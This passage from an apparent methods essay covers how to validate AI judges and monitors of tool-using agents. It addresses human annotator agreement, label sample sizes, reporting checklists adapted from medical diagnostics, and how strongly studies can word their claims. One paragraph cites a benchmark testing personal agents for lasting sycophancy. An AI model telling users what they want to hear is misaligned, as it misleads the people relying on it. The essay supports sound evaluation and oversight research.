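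Gurram later replaced the two-person agreement figures with results from three annotators, so these counts are provisional. The latest version of the paper, retitled *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, withdraws the 0.62 figure and the claim about rejection and recovery. It replaces the judge with a program that checks answers against the results of the correct tool calls, and compares paired runs with and without the injected error. One wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points when the altered call ran without an error message. The model judges detected only a fraction of this increase.

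This could be partly because the annotators compared answers with descriptive references, a limitation that Gurram now lists. For example, if a reference describes what a good weather answer should contain but doesn't give the actual temperature, neither a judge nor any number of annotators can tell whether the agent reported the weather in London or in Manchester.

Gurram also withdrew the claim that the monitor reduces hallucinations in every model that calls tools, because the reduction reflected how often the agent declined to answer. For example, the second version's counts for GPT-4o-mini show that the monitor stopped 201 of 600 answers, of which 133 would have been wrong and 68 right, according to the automatic labels. Stopping 201 answers at random would have caught about 112 wrong ones.

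### Are 50 labels enough?

The April version of *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* recommends that any study using a model as a judge report the judge's agreement with at least 50 human labels, the direction of the judge's bias, and corrected estimates. All three are worth reporting, but 50 labels are rarely enough to estimate them. The next table shows the approximate 95% margins of error for Gurram's results at three sample sizes, assuming that every label is correct.

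| Labels | Agreement (75%) | κ (0.43) | Bias (13 points) | Share of ensemble-accepted answers that the annotator accepts (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | ±0.27 | ±13 points | ±24 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±0.19 | ±9 points | ±17 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±0.10 | ±5 points | ±8 points |

With 50 labels, Gurram's κ could have been anywhere from 0.16 to 0.70. The margin of error on the bias would have been as large as the bias, so the study would have had no better than an even chance of detecting it. The corrected estimates would have been even less reliable, because the 76% would have come from only 12 or 13 answers.

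Fifty labels can be enough to reject a bad method. With that many, substring matching would have had an interval of about −0.19 to 0.29, well below any level that would justify using it. Showing that a judge is good or measuring rare misbehaviour takes more labels.

The recommendation also doesn't specify how many people should supply the labels, so a lone author could meet it by labelling every answer. Suppose a study has room for 100 human judgments. One person labelling 100 answers would reduce the margin on κ from 0.27 to 0.19 but leave human–human agreement unknown. If two people labelled the same 50 answers and agreed on 92%, as Gurram's two annotators did, the margin on their agreement would be about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether people can do the task consistently, which Gurram's seven shared answers could not establish.

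## Reporting the quality of the human reference

Gurram's paper names the annotator, gives the size of the overlap and prints the full table of counts, so readers can test how ten wrong labels would change its κ. Without such details, which many papers leave out, readers can't tell whether the human reference is strong or weak.

### What papers report now

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, measured how fully papers on natural language processing (NLP) describe their human annotation. They searched for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", in papers published at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues from 2018 to 2025. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then filled in a 26-category form for each annotation task it found. The data set covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

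| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Labelling guidelines, released with the paper | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually describe who the annotators were and how much they labelled, but rarely give enough detail for others to repeat the work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that researchers may have taken a step, such as training their annotators, without reporting it.

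The researchers used a model to extract these rates from the papers, and checked its labels against human labels for 72 tasks in 41 other papers. The model matched the adjudicated labels on 79.9% of entries, while two people matched each other on 79.2%. That comparison favours the model, because adjudicated labels contain fewer errors than one person's. The model matched individual annotators' labels on only 74.8% of entries, although its average α with them was slightly higher than the average between people (0.602 against 0.585). The model is therefore roughly as reliable as a second reader. People agreed less on categories that need interpretation, including whether guidelines are available, so the 34.1% figure is less certain than a figure for something like pay. The keyword search may also favour papers with more careful annotation, in which case the true rates are lower.

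Papers that use people to evaluate a model's output leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that use people to build a data set. Human labels for validating a judge serve a similar purpose to these evaluations, and a paper's main result may depend on them just as much.

In 2022, ACL introduced a checklist that asks authors to reflect on data, annotation and ethics. To see whether it helped, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the share of applicable details that each paper reported for each task. The average share was already rising before 2022. It then moved up slightly and kept rising, but more slowly. The growing number of evaluation studies doesn't explain the slowdown, because reporting levelled off at about the same time in data-set papers. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, since NeurIPS had introduced a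 similar one in 2021.

The researchers recommend that papers report every relevant detail of every annotation task, including annotators' backgrounds when the labels are subjective, and that evaluation studies give much more detail. However, a fully described reference can still be weak. The score leaves out agreement and adjudication when a task has only one annotator, so a study could score 100% even if its author labelled everything alone.

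### A protocol that tests only the judge

Norman and colleagues propose a validation protocol based on their tests of 21 judges. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than κ, which corrects for chance agreement. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement has a κ of only about 0.48.

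They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but at that level 85% agreement would give a κ of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people labelled as ties, while κ seems to include them. Suppose people call 19% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers. A judge that never calls a tie but matches 85% of the other labels would agree with people on 69% of all comparisons. Chance agreement would be about 41%, which gives a κ of 0.48. Without the ties, κ would be 0.70. A study therefore has to report both which statistic it used and how it handled unclear labels.

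The second problem they found was that consistent judges can be biased. Besides Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency across repeated runs, yet its choices were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. The protocol has five steps:

1. Report κ or α next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and report its position bias.
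3. Run the judge at least three times and report how consistent its verdicts are.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness.
5. If consistency is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

All five steps test the judge. The first compares it with human labels without checking who gave them, how many people labelled each item or whether they agreed. A judge could therefore pass every step by repeating its annotators' mistakes, although the fourth step makes this less likely because two benchmarks are less likely to share one annotator's habits. The protocol makes most sense for established benchmarks whose labels other researchers have already examined. Researchers who collect their own labels for agent trajectories have to examine those labels themselves. They may also have to drop the second step,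 because there is no order to swap when a judge reads one trajectory at a time.

### What medicine asks of a reference test

Medical researchers have long had to describe the standard against which they score a new test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. It defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. By those definitions, human labels are usually only a reference standard.

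About a third of the items transfer to judge validation with little change.

| STARD item | What to report about a judge study |
|---|---|
| 9 | Whether the trajectories are a random sample, a consecutive series or whatever was convenient |
| 10b, 11 | The labelling procedure, in enough detail to repeat, and why the researchers chose it |
| 12b | What counts as each label, and whether the researchers decided this in advance |
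| 13a | Whether the people running the judge had access to the human labels |
| 13b | Whether annotators had access to the judge's verdicts |
| 15, 16 | What happened to unclear and missing labels or verdicts |
| 18 | The intended sample size and the reason for it |
| 23 | A table of the judge's verdicts against the human labels |
| 24 | Estimates of accuracy with their intervals |

Item 13a applies to a language model judge because the person writing its prompt can see the reference labels, even if the model isn't given them. When Gurram later tried several judges and prompts on the 100 labelled answers, κ ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and Gurram had written the best prompt after inspecting that sample. The highest κ would probably be lower on new answers.

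A few STARD items have no obvious counterpart in validating AI judges. For example, STARD includes the time between two tests because a patient's illness can change in that time, but a recorded trajectory does not change.

Reporting checklists seem to help, though often only modestly. After the first STARD checklist appeared in 2003, papers reported 1.4 more of its items on average (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). *Has the quality of reporting improved* compares 39 articles in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with 27 from 2019, after the journal made STARD mandatory. The share that described how participants entered the sample rose from 56% to 93%, and the share that gave objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%. Other changes at the journal could have contributed. Still, requiring specific items may work better than asking authors to reflect on broad topics, as the ACL checklist does.

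Authors use STARD to report a study, while reviewers use QUADAS-2 to assess finished ones. QUADAS-2 covers four areas: patient selection, the new test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients and timing of the tests. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, a review that uses QUADAS-2, rates the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. For the first three areas, reviewers also assess whether the study applies to their own question.

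Reviewers reach these ratings through short questions that they adapt to their topic. In *Diagnostic accuracy of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs) in urine*, the reviewers wrote guidance on each question and tried it on four studies before assessing the rest. For agent studies, useful questions about the reference standard could include whether annotators saw enough to recognise the behaviour and whether they labelled each trajectory before seeing the judge's verdict. Under flow, reviewers could ask whether every sampled trajectory was labelled and included in the analysis. A study that dropped disputed trajectories would rate poorly on that question.

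*Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* notes that QUADAS-2 is not meant to produce an overall score. It makes sense to avoid an overall score for judge studies too, because a large random sample can't make up for annotators who copied the judge.

### A reporting form

The form below combines the STARD items with items for problems specific to agent trajectories. It covers only the human reference, so a paper also needs to report the judge's exact model version, prompt, input and settings. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting these whenever a model is used as an annotator.

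| Field | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label definition | The question, the possible answers, the rules for borderline cases and any later changes | Two studies can use the same name for different labels |
| Information shown | What the annotators saw and how it differed from the judge's input | The judge may have misread the evidence or never received it |
| Annotators | How many, their expertise, training and pay, and any ties to the authors or the judge's prompt | They may be unable to spot an error, or may share the authors' assumptions |
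| Labels per item | How many people labelled each item | With one label, a judge's error looks the same as an annotator's |
| Overlap | How many items have two or more independent labels, and how the researchers chose them | A tiny or easy overlap says little about the rest |
| Human–human agreement | Counts, κ and a 95% interval for each label, before any discussion | People may agree well on one label and poorly on another |
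| Adjudication | Who settled disagreements, what they had seen and how many labels changed | The rule can move the judge's score by several points |
| Blinding | Whether annotators knew the verdict, the agent or the answer key, and whether the prompt's author knew the labels | Either side can influence the other |
| Sampling | How the researchers chose the trajectories, the planned number and any weights | Raw rates from a stratified sample can mislead |
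| Judge-by-human table | Counts for each label, including unclear cases | Readers can calculate the statistic they need |
| Raw labels | Every annotator's original labels, with item identifiers and the judge's verdicts | Others can try another adjudication rule or test another judge |
| Human error | How the main result changes if a plausible number of labels are wrong | The usual intervals assume that every label is right |

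A reported interval needs a label saying what it represents. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 0.893 between pairs of annotators, followed by a range of 0.890 to 0.900. This is probably the range across the three pairs, since 0.89, 0.89 and 0.90 average 0.893. It is too narrow to be a confidence interval from 100 trajectories. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.94 for agreement, and from roughly 0.68 to 0.88 for the annotators' κ of 0.782.

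A paper should also measure human–human and judge–human agreement on the same scale. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests personal agents for lasting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Four of its authors labelled 50 tasks on six measures, and their agreement with each other had an α of 0.68. The judge agreed with their majority label 88% of the time, but any score within one point of the label counted as agreement. If the rating scale has five points, two raters who answered at random would agree 52% of the time under that rule. The paper's released files include the agreement calculations and full tables of the judge's scores against the labels, so readers can apply a stricter rule.

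*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, shows why papers have to report agreement separately for each label. One annotator judged whether each of 75 runs had succeeded, without knowing the agent's model or the judge panel's verdict, and matched the panel on 68 of them (κ = 0.81, 90% interval 0.70 to 0.92). The paper also reports a human–human κ of 0.66, but that measures agreement on how well agents used their tools, in a check of 23 pairs of runs. The two values therefore don't show that the panel agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

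### The form applied to two studies

The next table fills in the form for the first version of Gurram's AgentProp-Bench paper and for Im's tau2-bench study. The intervals for human–human agreement are approximate and come from the published figures. Those for the tau2-bench study do not account for repeated runs of the same task, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

| Field | AgentProp-Bench, first version | tau2-bench study |
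|---|---|---|
| Label definition | Whether the final answer matches the reference on the core fact | Task correctness, policy compliance and database change; the policy rule changed after the first round |
| Information shown | Final answer and reference answer | Policy, customer's situation, full transcript, and database changes with their results |
| Annotators | The author | The author and a product manager at the same company |
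| Labels per item | One | Two |
| Overlap | 7 of 100 answers | All 120 episodes |
| Human–human agreement | 6 of 7 (42% to 99.6%) | κ = 0.69 for task correctness (0.56 to 0.82), 0.48 for database change (0.31 to 0.64), 0.31 for policy in the second round (0.10 to 0.52) |
| Adjudication | None; the author's label is the reference | Discussion settled 80 of 360 labels, with a written justification for each |
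| Blinding | Not described in the account of the labelling | Annotators did not see verdicts, the agent's model, the safeguard setting or the answer key |
| Sampling | 10 to 12 answers per model, across three domains; unweighted | Stratified by domain, safeguard setting and the evaluators' pattern of disagreement; weighted |
| Judge-by-human table | 19 both accept, 6 only the judge accepts, 19 only the annotator accepts, 56 both reject | Weighted agreement for each label, and both kinds of error for task correctness |
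| Raw labels | Released | Released, including labels from before adjudication |
| Human error | Intervals for the judge's κ, which treat the labels as correct | Main comparisons repeated on the 280 labels that needed no adjudication |

The tau2-bench study has the stronger reference in most rows, but the quality of that reference varies across its three labels, and a single pooled κ would have hidden this variation. AgentProp-Bench's results table is more convenient because readers can recalculate κ from its four counts.

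Im chose episodes partly according to how the automated evaluators disagreed, so anyone who tests a new judge on the tau2-bench labels will need the weights that Im recorded.

Neither study's analysis of human error covers mistakes that the annotators share with each other or with the judge. Both studies also relied on their author as an annotator. AgentProp-Bench had only seven labels from anyone else, and the other annotator in the tau2-bench study worked at the author's company. Asking an outsider to label 30 or 40 randomly chosen items using the written guide would improve either study with fairly little effort.

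### What a study can claim

The evidence in the form determines how strongly a paper can word its conclusion. The sentences below use results from the two studies and *RideWay* where possible. The last three are invented examples.

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| One annotator, with no second labels for this question | "The panel matched one annotator on 68 of 75 trajectories. We don't know whether another person would give the same labels." |
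| One annotator and a very small overlap | "The ensemble matched the author on 75 of 100 answers (κ = 0.43, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.62). A second person labelled seven answers, too few to estimate human–human agreement." |
| Two independent annotators who often disagree | "Our annotators agreed poorly on policy compliance (κ = 0.31), so we don't rank the judges on it." |
| Two independent, blinded annotators who agree fairly well | "The judge passed about 92% of the episodes that our annotators marked as failed tasks, so we don't use it to measure task success." |
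| Three or more annotators and a replacement test with a margin chosen in advance | "On task success, the judge can replace one of our annotators for trajectories like these, within a margin of 0.1." |
| Human labels and a plausible range for their error rates | "If our annotators wrongly flag 0 to 2% of compliant runs, and their errors are independent of the judge's, the judge catches 70% to 100% of violations." |
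| Violations that the researchers planted | "The judge caught 45 of the 50 violations we planted (95% interval 78% to 97%). It may catch fewer natural ones." |

Only the last two rows support a claim about how often the judge detects actual violations, and both do so only under certain conditions. The other rows support claims about agreement with particular people, so for those, the abstract and methods should both use "agreement with our annotators" instead of "accuracy".

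The same care applies to a misbehaviour rate corrected with human labels. If the corrected rate is 6%, researchers can report that "our annotators would have flagged about 6% of these runs".
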